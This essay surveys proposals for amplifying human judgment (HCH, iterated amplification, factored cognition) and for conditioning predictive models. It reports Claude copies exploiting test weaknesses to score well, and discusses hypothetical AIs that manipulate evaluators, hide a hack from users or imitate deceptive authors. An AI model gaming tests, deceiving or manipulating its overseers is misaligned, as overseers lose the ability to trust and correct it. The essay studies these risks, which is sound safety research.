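The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that our desires determine what is good for us should idealize those desires. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to replace the battery. Sobel answers that idealization gives people a more accurate understanding of what their options would be like, just as rinsing between flavors of ice cream helps a taster taste each one accurately.

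This is a good argument for giving Bob more information, but it supports giving him extra time only if he uses it to understand the options better. It also leaves open what else about him his designers should improve. Arbital mentions several candidates, including better self-understanding, more self-control, and time to consider more arguments as long as they aren't "hacking my brain". That last condition is sensible, but someone has to decide which arguments count as hacking.

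Every such choice changes the base distribution. Perfect memory would solve the problem with the notes, but Bob might keep every grudge and fright at full strength for a million years. His designers could instead reset him each week and pass on only what he had written down. That would spare him the loneliness, but his values could still drift through the notes. If they kept him permanently calm, he might not feel the alarm that would have made him reject a bad plan. The order in which he reads his books could also matter.

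There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding copies and time. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith puts more trust in a modest idealization, a solitary "ghost" that can observe all of space and time with endless patience but is not much smarter than the real person, and trusts the ghost less once it starts copying itself and building civilizations.

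The choice would matter less if different idealizations led to the same conclusions. Christiano hoped to let reflection run until it had converged adequately. Operators could check for convergence by running Bob under several arrangements and comparing his plans. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because all the Bobs might have fallen for the same bad argument.

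Christiano later became more wary of relying on "very alien humans", who might behave strangely and would be hard for an AI to reason about. He came to prefer people as similar as possible to those who will really exist. A comment on Carlsmith's essay similarly recommends idealizing people in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. For example, Bob might get an extra month, after which he and his colleagues would decide whether he should have a year. This keeps each decision close to conditions that people have experienced. But the commenter warned that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, since people have conflicting desires and each way of improving them may favor some desires over others. To keep up with Bob, his colleagues would also soon need extra time, or many more colleagues.

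## Many humans consulting one another

Operators could spread the work over many copies of one person, each thinking for a day or less, instead of giving that person a million years alone. No copy runs long enough to go mad. Each reads a question, asks for help with parts of it, and writes an answer, as people often do at work. This requires a problem that can be divided into pieces that someone can handle in a day without understanding the rest.

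### How HCH works

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

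*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Hugh can't assess them in a day, so he asks the machine which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The copy of Hugh who gets the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The copy who gets the construction question asks what comparable projects cost. Eventually a copy gets a question small enough to look up, such as what one city paid per kilometer of tram line, and sends back the answer.

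The copies then pass their answers back up the tree. The construction copy uses a dozen past projects to make an estimate for each design, and the cost copy adds maintenance and disruption. Hugh, at the top, might learn that one design saves $300 million but leaves two poor districts without a station. He decides which matters more and answers the city. Copies lower down will have made smaller value judgments of the same kind, such as how many months of roadworks a faster line is worth.

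When HCH is the base distribution, A is the distribution of answers that the top copy of the human gives. Those answers vary because a copy might think of different sub-questions on different runs.

A commenter asked Christiano what a limited version could achieve with ten levels of people, each of whom has one day and can ask ten questions. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people, whose days add up to three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material without reading it. He added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter also doubted it, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

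### Questions that loop back

Write H(Q, M) for Hugh's answer to question Q when he has machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

If Hugh always breaks questions into smaller ones and answers the smallest himself, only one machine satisfies the equation. But suppose that when someone asks whether a bridge is safe, Hugh puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. Then a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both satisfy the equation.

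The same commenter raised a worse possibility, an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it word for word. If every copy consults the machine first, a machine that gives this answer to every question also satisfies the equation. Christiano accepted that HCH has no unique answer in such cases. He said designers would need to rule out the bad solutions themselves and shouldn't count on a method to find the right one on its own.

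One fix is to give each question a budget of calls, which Hugh divides among his sub-questions. When the budget runs out, he has to answer alone. Every finite budget then produces a definite answer, but the answers may never converge as the budget grows. For example, if each copy of Hugh reverses the answer he gets from the copy below him, the top answer flips every time the tree gains a level.

### Taking turns and delegating

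Ought, a nonprofit, studied whether people could solve hard problems this way. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* compares several ways of combining the work of people who each have 15 minutes. Under iteration, workers take turns, each improving the previous worker's notes. Under recursion, a worker hands sub-questions to others, who may do the same. HCH is recursion with no limit on the number of calls.

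Iteration keeps all the notes in one place, so it works only while they are short enough to read. If reading them takes 14 minutes, a worker has one minute left to contribute. Recursion lets the total material grow without limit, but each worker sees only a small part of it. Workers can also pass each other pointers, which are labels that stand for something large, such as a book or a list of a million items, and open only the parts they need.

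With pointers, either arrangement can carry out any computation that a computer can, because each worker can perform one step of a program. If some program could design a cure for cancer, a large enough tree of people could run it. But they would only be carrying out the program's steps, so their good sense would not influence the design.

Ought also points out that recursion is demanding. If the person at the top splits the question badly, the final answer will be wrong even if everyone else does well. A mistake further down can spread upward unless the person who receives it is careful.

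### Iterated amplification

Nobody can run a billion copies of Hugh, so Christiano proposed an approximation called iterated amplification. It repeats two steps:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI model.
2. Developers train a new model to give the answers that this whole team gave, and its copies become the helpers in the next round.

At first the model's answers are random, so the person effectively works alone, and the model learns the simple answers that the person can give unaided. The person can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. With two sub-questions per person, 100 rounds would approximate a tree of 2^100 people, although no more than one level of it exists at a time.

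*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). A model that matched Amp(M) exactly would satisfy the HCH equation. Real models imitate Amp(M) inexactly, which creates other dangers.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to some other item, and had to work out where an item ends up after many applications. A question about 32 applications can be split into two, first finding where the item ends up after 16 and then where 16 more take it from there. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than one trained directly on correct answers. It needed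 between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of solved examples.

So a model can learn to solve problems from a teacher that can only divide them. In these experiments, the teacher was a short program that the researchers had written, and they said the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks.

### Can hard thinking be divided?

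HCH is meant to raise p' by dividing research into ordinary steps that keep c' low, much as paper lets people do long multiplication one step at a time. The main premise is that hard problems can be divided this way. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses its title phrase to mean breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

Christiano and colleagues give several reasons to expect this to work. A team of copies needs to be only slightly better than a single copy, because the next round starts from the improved version. If each round made the model 10% better, 50 rounds would make it 117 times better. The copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They also have no rivalries or careers to protect, and human organizations often outperform individuals even though their members have both.

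People in successful organizations usually know far more about the whole project than HCH's workers would. One engineer who criticized the idea recalled teams of ten whose members constantly explained things to each other, because the best solution to a laser problem might be to change an algorithm or to notice that the customer needed something else. The engineer expected that 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, would get nowhere.

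Yudkowsky gave a concrete example of the same worry in a written exchange with Christiano. He asked how workers who are smart but know only arithmetic, and who can each learn algebra within a day, would ever invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks using the curvature of the error, without computing the huge table of second derivatives that describes that curvature. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The workers could get there by running a program they didn't understand, but then they would be like a dog trained to operate a computer.

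Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment, and that he expected such systems to do things that looked even harder to him. When Yudkowsky had earlier used calculus as the example, Christiano argued that workers can share anything they can formalize by writing down definitions and rules. On this view, intuition only gets people to the same conclusions faster. This seems right for using calculus once someone has written down its rules, but less convincing for inventing it, because the inventor may need to hold several half-formed ideas in mind at once.

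Christiano also conceded that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. HCH therefore can't solve a problem that Bob couldn't solve with unlimited time, no matter how many copies of him it uses.

### Experiments on dividing up work

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two web apps used in its early experiments with human participants. Mosaic made participants divide questions recursively, and Relay let them organize the work however they liked. In the relay experiments, programmers took ten-minute turns on difficult mathematical programming problems. One participant sometimes inherited a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The same person made good progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

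A researcher had predicted much of this before anyone played. For one proposed problem, finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly five cubes, the researcher expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person, if it finished at all. However, Ought's participants were strangers who had to work out how to collaborate as they went. Copies of one trained model could all follow the same detailed protocol, so these trials probably underestimate what HCH could do.

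Ought then turned to evaluating arguments. In a January 2020 report listed on its *Factored Cognition* pages, participants judged arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. Ought expected larger trees and more varied evidence to improve the results, but the published experiments did not settle whether the approach works. Language models soon made such tests cheaper. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* used decomposition to help GPT-3, a 2020 model that was poor at arithmetic, do toy calculations that it otherwise couldn't.

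Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

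For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often signs that the model had become confused. The system completed the puzzle without error.

Voting is what made this possible. Suppose a single answer is right with probability r, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer is then the first to get k votes ahead with probability

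1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k).

Error rates in the experiment were around one in a thousand, so take r = 0.999.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so even very long tasks need only a few more votes per step. This is a good answer to the worry that long chains of ordinary steps almost always fail at some step.

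But voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If 60% of the answers make the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%. Even in this uniform puzzle, errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and with looser filters, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected by chance.

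The puzzle also suited decomposition unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, each move depended only on the current position and the previous move, and every move was clearly right or wrong. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and left insight for future work. In a preliminary extension, models also proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them, and the results on multiplying large numbers were promising.

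Splitting a task well is harder when no split is given. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that models may skip necessary sub-tasks or add irrelevant ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also combines tiny sub-tasks with majority votes, notes that an early failure in a fixed plan spreads to everything that depends on it. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) says that splitting helps only if the product of the sub-tasks' success rates exceeds the success rate on the whole task. If a model solves the whole task half the time, five equally reliable sub-tasks would each have to succeed more than 87% of the time.

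Splitting doesn't always pass that test. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on grade-school mathematics problems. A model that answered directly got 33% right, and one that reasoned step by step got 93.2%. Making a plan first and then carrying it out scored no better, at 92.7%, and used 18% more text.

These results strongly support dividing up long tasks when someone already knows the procedure. They provide little evidence about problems where finding the procedure is the hard part, which include most of the problems people would want HCH to solve.

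### Good parts and a bad whole

HCH might be able to solve hard problems and still give answers that could be dangerous, even if every worker means well. Yudkowsky argued this using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules for rearranging symbols. Searle took the man's ignorance as evidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, but the man then has no way to order the food he likes. Similarly, kind people who each carry out one step of a computation can't make it kind if none of them understands what it is for.

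Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought systems become dangerous when something inside them searches hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. Some critics think this merely moves the safety problem to the strategy for combining the agents. Christiano accepted that "we're back to square one" if the agents did end up running a dangerous search.

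Under the earlier bound on harm from individual steps, each of HCH's 1.1 billion workers would need a chance of doing harm below about one in 10^16 to keep c' to one in ten million. Redundancy could make this requirement much easier to meet. If three workers answered every question independently, and a harmful answer was accepted only when all three gave it, a rate of one in a million per worker would be more than enough. But copies of one person are likely to make the same mistakes, and checking individual answers would not catch the harm Yudkowsky described, which no individual worker does.

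Large trees may also select for persuasive messages without anyone intending it. One critic imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. Most such messages would go nowhere, but a billion workers would produce many of them, and the most persuasive would travel furthest, whether or not they were true. Defenders reply that a tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. This would help against messages the checkers recognize as bad, but an argument that persuades Hugh might persuade his checkers too.

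### What people lose when they see only a small piece

One way to protect workers from such messages is to limit what each of them can read. Christiano guessed that a worker who might receive any of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe, and that 10^30 would probably be too many. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10^8 inputs would allow messages of two words, and 10^30 would allow messages of about seven. Designers could in principle check every input in the smaller set for any that would make the worker behave badly.

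Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written extensively about AI safety, objected that people in this position would lose much of what makes them useful. A good translator relies on a feel for language that comes from years of reading whole sentences, and can't explain most of it. Someone who sees two words at a time can't apply it. Dai argued that the same is true of the habits that make people safe assistants, such as noticing what a request really means, judging what the user would object to, and leaving the user in control. A worker who sees only a tiny fragment of the task would take words too literally without realizing it.

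Christiano accepted that some abilities would disappear, but he answered that the system could recover them from outside sources, for instance by learning to use the work of human translators. He also distinguished incompetence from disloyalty. An AI that hacks a bank to make money because it doesn't know the user would object has made a mistake, which he thought a reasonably competent system could avoid. It would be much worse if the AI hid the hack so that the user couldn't correct it. Dai replied that learning from outside humans brings back the original dilemma, because large pieces of information might corrupt the process and small ones might leave out what matters.

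*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that workers also need context to recognize harm. Running over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting might be acceptable in a city full of pigeons, but not if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Nobody can list every exception in advance, and giving each worker the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the task.

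This weakens the idea that c' is low because every step is human, since people in ordinary jobs can usually see what they are doing and ask what it is for. Giving HCH's workers longer assignments and more background would preserve more of their judgment, but would also expose them to more material that could mislead them.

How a worker phrases a sub-question can also matter. Suppose someone divides "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" A tired worker could easily write this harmless-looking split, but answering the second question means optimizing all-out for a rough guess about the user's values. Christiano preferred to ask what one should do given that the first answer is only a best guess, since a good answer would then include checking with the user.

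### Searching for an insight

Some discoveries don't seem to come from a series of small steps. A chemist may struggle with a problem for months and then suddenly see the answer, without being able to say where it came from. Christiano granted that HCH might have to imitate this by brute force. Workers would generate a huge number of ideas of the kind people have, and other workers would evaluate them until one passed.

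This brings back the selection that amplification was supposed to make unnecessary. If one idea in a million solves the problem, the tree has to select as strongly as a quantilizer at q = 0.000001, but the selection now happens inside A, so it isn't counted in the quantilizer's 1/q.

Suppose the tree keeps drawing ideas until the evaluator accepts one. Let g be the fraction of real solutions that the evaluator accepts, and f the fraction of disasters that it accepts by mistake. The ratio of accepted disasters to accepted solutions is

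c'/p' = (c/p) × (f/g).

On the hard task, c/p is one in ten. An evaluator that accepts disasters as often as real solutions leaves that ratio unchanged, as Bob did when he stopped at the first plan that looked right. An evaluator that accepts nearly all real solutions but only one disaster in a thousand lowers it to one in 10,000.

Christiano described the remaining problem as building a secure enough evaluator, and noted that the evaluation could be much larger than the search. A tree might use a billion questions to evaluate a single promising idea. As with Bob, this should work best in mathematics. It would help with a new organism only if workers who each examined a small part could see the danger.

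The search could also return something more active than a plan, such as a program that predicts experimental results very well because it contains a capable AI with its own aims. Christiano responded that such a program would have to think about how to subvert the system, and that workers could look for this thinking. He expected looking for it to require easier searches than the one that had produced the program, so the defense wouldn't be circular. But the defense again assumes that people can understand a complicated mind by dividing it into small pieces.

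Training can make the evaluator's job harder. In his critique, Armstrong imagines a person who runs several helpers and stops once one produces a plan they like. The next model learns to produce likable plans quickly, and after a few rounds it may be very good at manipulating people. Suppose there is one manipulative answer for every 10,000 honest ones, and the person is twice as likely to accept a manipulative answer as an honest one. If each new model learns only from accepted answers, after ten rounds there will be about one manipulative answer for every ten honest ones. The trend would reverse if the person accepted manipulative answers half as often as honest ones.

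A 2026 experiment shows how strongly a capable group can search. In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers had reached 23% after seven days. The copies proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, they had closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

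The copies also exploited weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic had worked hard to prevent this, for example by balancing the true and false answers at every level of difficulty. On the mathematics and coding tests, the copies still found several ways to score well without using the weak teacher or the strong model's hidden abilities, although the point of the exercise was to use them. Anthropic therefore ran the main search on a third dataset, which was harder to exploit. Anthropic could spot the problem because it knew what a legitimate method should look like. The evaluators inside HCH may not know this, because they would be judging ideas that no human had ever had.

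## Humans with AI tools, and requests for exceptional human work

The easiest way to amplify humans is to give them an AI assistant, because people can start using one today. Asking a language model for the work of an exceptionally able human is even simpler, since it requires no person. In both cases, the operators may still call the result a human distribution even though much of its content comes from an AI.

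### How an assistant changes what people consider

In the shop example, an ordinary manager had a 1% chance of deleting the complaints form. Suppose the manager asks an AI assistant for ideas, and 60% of its lists include moving the form behind a login page. This stops complaints just as well as deleting the form, so it also scores 100 and does 1,000 units of hidden damage. If the manager picks this idea one time in five when it appears, the manager has a 12% chance of moving the form. The expected damage is then 120 units, compared with 10 for the unaided manager, and a quantilizer based on this manager with q = 0.2 would move the form 60% of the time.

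The manager is as honest as before, but accepting a bad idea is much easier than thinking of one. The assistant's omissions also affect the result. If it never suggests phoning unhappy customers, the manager may not think of it.

The formula for HCH's evaluator applies here too, with the person as the evaluator. For plans that come from the assistant, c and p become c_t and p_t, the probabilities that one of its proposals is disastrous or solves the task:

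c'/p' = (c_t/p_t) × (f/g).

We can't estimate c_t/p_t from the long record of human decisions, because that ratio depends only on the tool. The person's contribution is f/g. If f equals g, the person adds no protection and the assisted human is as dangerous as the assistant, but if f is zero, even a malicious assistant can't cause a disaster this way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In at least one case, f was very close to zero. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes bringing together two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the right situation to extend them to.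 After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the step that Alpöge thought would most astonish other mathematicians.

An unaided mathematician might eventually have found a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. But more than 150 years of failed attempts had made it clear that p was tiny, and a person with an AI assistant succeeded.

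The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. People trust the result because a computer can check every step of a Lean proof, not because it looks like human work. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offered human readers a 265-page guide, which still rested on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

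*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

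The theorem would still be true even if a hostile AI had written all 17 million lines. People only had to judge whether the short statement at the end meant what they thought it meant.

### Checking work without a proof checker

Now suppose a doctor and an AI assistant design a cancer drug trial. No program can confirm that the design is safe, so f/g depends on how well people notice mistakes in an assistant's work. Recent experiments suggest that people often miss them.

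Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning problems and optional access to a chatbot set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If we treat wrong answers as stand-ins for disasters, f/g is about 0.86, so human review would lower the ratio of disasters to solutions by only about 14%. The HCH example needed an evaluator with f/g of about 0.001.

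These participants were ordinary people solving problems from a test designed to have tempting wrong answers. Experts do better, but not by enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, so f/g was about 0.62. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, which is somewhat reassuring if disasters tend to look like large errors, though a deliberately disguised disaster would not.

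Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer performed like these experts and made mistakes independently, getting f/g below one in a thousand would require unanimous approval from 15 of them. That requirement would also reject about 79% of the good plans. Real reviewers would probably make many of the same mistakes, so even 15 might not be enough.

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice that one group received, and that group did significantly worse. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans and found that most knew AI makes mistakes and many said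 they checked its output. Such awareness evidently doesn't ensure that people spot the mistakes.

Average performance can hide the danger. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that when Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than unaided participants if it was right, and 15 points less accurate if it was wrong. On those figures, a chatbot that is right only 38% of the time breaks even, so operators who looked only at the average would welcome one that was right more often than that, even though people mostly accept its mistakes.

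Assistance can also make review more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether debt cases met the requirements for a court to rule against someone who hadn't responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%. They made 62% fewer errors on the requirement about the balance owed. The reviewers were answering narrow questions about documents, which is probably as close as most office work gets to using a proof checker. Shaw and Nave also found that people overruled bad advice far more often when they had an incentive to be accurate and got immediate feedback on each answer. Designers can offer incentives for most tasks, but they can't give immediate feedback on a plan whose side effects take ten years to appear.

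AI systems could do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An assistant that leaves a side effect out of its plan would create the same kind of error. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell how many good plans a panel of AI reviewers would reject.

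### Asking for an exceptional person

A language model trained to predict text can also serve as a base distribution without a human operating it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by that person's description of what they intend to do. The model then continues the text as such a person might. The post acknowledges that the model might instead write as someone who isn't good but thinks they are.

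To get better answers, the operator can ask for someone who is good and "extremely capable". As described earlier, this makes both solutions and disasters more likely. The guarantee weakens as well, for a reason that has nothing to do with the character of capable people. Suppose a fraction α of the texts in the base distribution B have some property, such as coming from an exceptional scientist. Conditioning on that property reduces the probability of every other text to zero and divides the rest by α. So for any text a, its new probability Q(a) satisfies

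Q(a) ≤ B(a) / α.

This is the quantilizer's bound with α in place of q. A quantilizer needs about a million samples to select for one-in-a-million ability, but an operator can prompt for it in a few words. The need for more samples, which would normally discourage operators from selecting too hard, is gone.

A prompt may select less strongly than its wording implies. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that there was no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a respected research group, the output at least looked like an attempt at a solution.

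### Who would have written it?

That experiment comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in which Hubinger and colleagues study how to get useful work out of a model that only predicts text. Their main worry is that a good predictor also has to predict who wrote the text. They compare a request for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with the same request in 2022. In 1990 the players were most likely two brilliant humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

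The reasoning is Bayes' theorem. Take these purely illustrative numbers:

- AI systems write 1% of all texts.
- One human text in ten million reaches some very high quality.
- One AI text in a thousand reaches it.

Suppose humans wrote 990 million of a billion texts and AI wrote the other 10 million. If 99 of the human texts and 10,000 of the AI texts reach the required quality, then AI wrote 10,000 of the 10,099 excellent texts, or about 99%. A model that predicts accurately will therefore usually continue a request for such a text as an AI would, even if the prompt never mentions AI.

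Telling the model that the author is human helps only as far as the model treats that statement as reliable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The risk grows as operators draw more samples and keep the best.

Most AI-written text is harmless, and so is the Riemann proof. But if one in 10,000 of the excellent AI texts came from a system trying to deceive its readers, the catastrophe rate could be about that high, a thousand times the rate assumed for ordinary humans. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter. It would also be unwise to trust a human researcher who did their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

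They add that the training data needn't contain any malicious AI. A model only has to assign some probability to one existing, and a request for something humans are very unlikely to produce raises that probability. This part of their argument is more speculative than the chess example, because it assumes that the model handles a very unlikely request by inferring how it could really have come about. The model might instead just write a mediocre paper with an impressive title.

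### The growth of AI-written text

The example's 1% was roughly the right order of magnitude a few years ago but is now too low for much of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year over the next two years, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

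Other measurements differ, partly because they count different things. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in about 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026, and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figure was about 1% for .edu and .gov sites. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), AI's share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025, so growth may have stalled there. AI use started later in mathematics, where the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged 17.6% of the proofs it sampled from research preprints by August 2026, using a threshold that almost never flags human work.

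The table shows how AI's share of all texts affects its share of good ones. The middle column uses a moderately high standard, which AI texts reach ten times as often as human texts. The last column uses the very high standard in the example, which AI texts reach 10,000 times as often.

| AI share of all texts | AI share at the moderate standard | AI share at the very high standard |
|---|---|---|
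| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 77% | 99.97% |

When AI's share of all text grows from 1% to 25%, little changes at the very high standard, where AI was already the likely author. But its share of moderately good work rises from 9% to 77%. At 1% of all text, AI must reach a standard more than 99 times as often as humans to be the likelier author, while at 25% it needs to do so only more than three times as often. So the growth of AI text mainly lowers the standard at which a request for human work starts returning mostly AI work.

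The relevant share is the one in the model's training data, which may differ from the web's because developers select what they train on. AI is also improving, so a larger fraction of its texts meets any given standard. After the mathematical results of 2026, a model trained on this year's text would reasonably predict that an AI helped produce a spectacular new theorem.

### Trying to get the human back

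Operators could rely on a checker and accept that an AI may have written the output, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof. Hubinger and colleagues considered this in 2023 and thought it unlikely to work in general, because almost nothing we want from a powerful AI is formally verifiable. Even a verified output could influence the people who read it. The Riemann checks are a better precedent than Hubinger and colleagues had, but only for mathematics and similar tasks.

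For everything else, the obvious remedy is to ask for a text from before AI could write well. If the prompt dates the text to 2015 and the model assigns no probability to the date being false, AI's share falls almost to zero, but even a small probability can raise it greatly. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that the date is false and the text comes from the web of 2026, where AI writes a quarter of the pages. AI's initial share is then 0.25%, yet it still accounts for 96% of texts at the very high standard. Reducing that 96% to 1% would require the chance of a false date to be about one in 250,000.

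Experiments on dated prompts suggest that models don't come close to this. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts telling models to ignore everything after a given date. These worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about later events, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Authorship is probably an indirect matter too, since someone requesting a scientific paper isn't asking whether AI existed when it was written.

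Models that reasoned before answering did better on the indirect questions, at roughly 50% to 70%. Better prompts also helped. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, which raised one model's success rate from 72% to about 90% on a test with 900 historical events. These experiments used older models and tested knowledge of events, not guesses about authorship, but a failure rate of one in ten is still far higher than one in 250,000.

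Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling training texts with accurate dates and web addresses, so that the model learns to rely on the labels. The web's records are too poor for this, since Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. A model that has read about later events may also treat an unfamiliar masterpiece from 2015 as fiction, or as a sign that someone has tampered with the evidence.

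Training only on texts from before AI became a capable writer is more reliable, because later text can't influence the model's output. But the model has no information about recent science, and it can't easily surpass the best human work because its training data contains nothing better.

Developers could instead keep recent texts and remove those that a detector attributes to AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram missed 19.4% of AI rewrites of older abstracts, and 98.5% after another program had reworded them to sound human. If AI wrote a quarter of the texts and a filter missed 19.4% of those, AI would have written about 6% of the remaining texts but still 99.8% of those that met the very high standard. The filter would have to miss no more than three AI texts in 10,000 to make human and AI authors equally likely at that standard. Even a perfect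 filter might fail against a superintelligence, because it could persuade humans to write what it wanted, as Hubinger and colleagues note.

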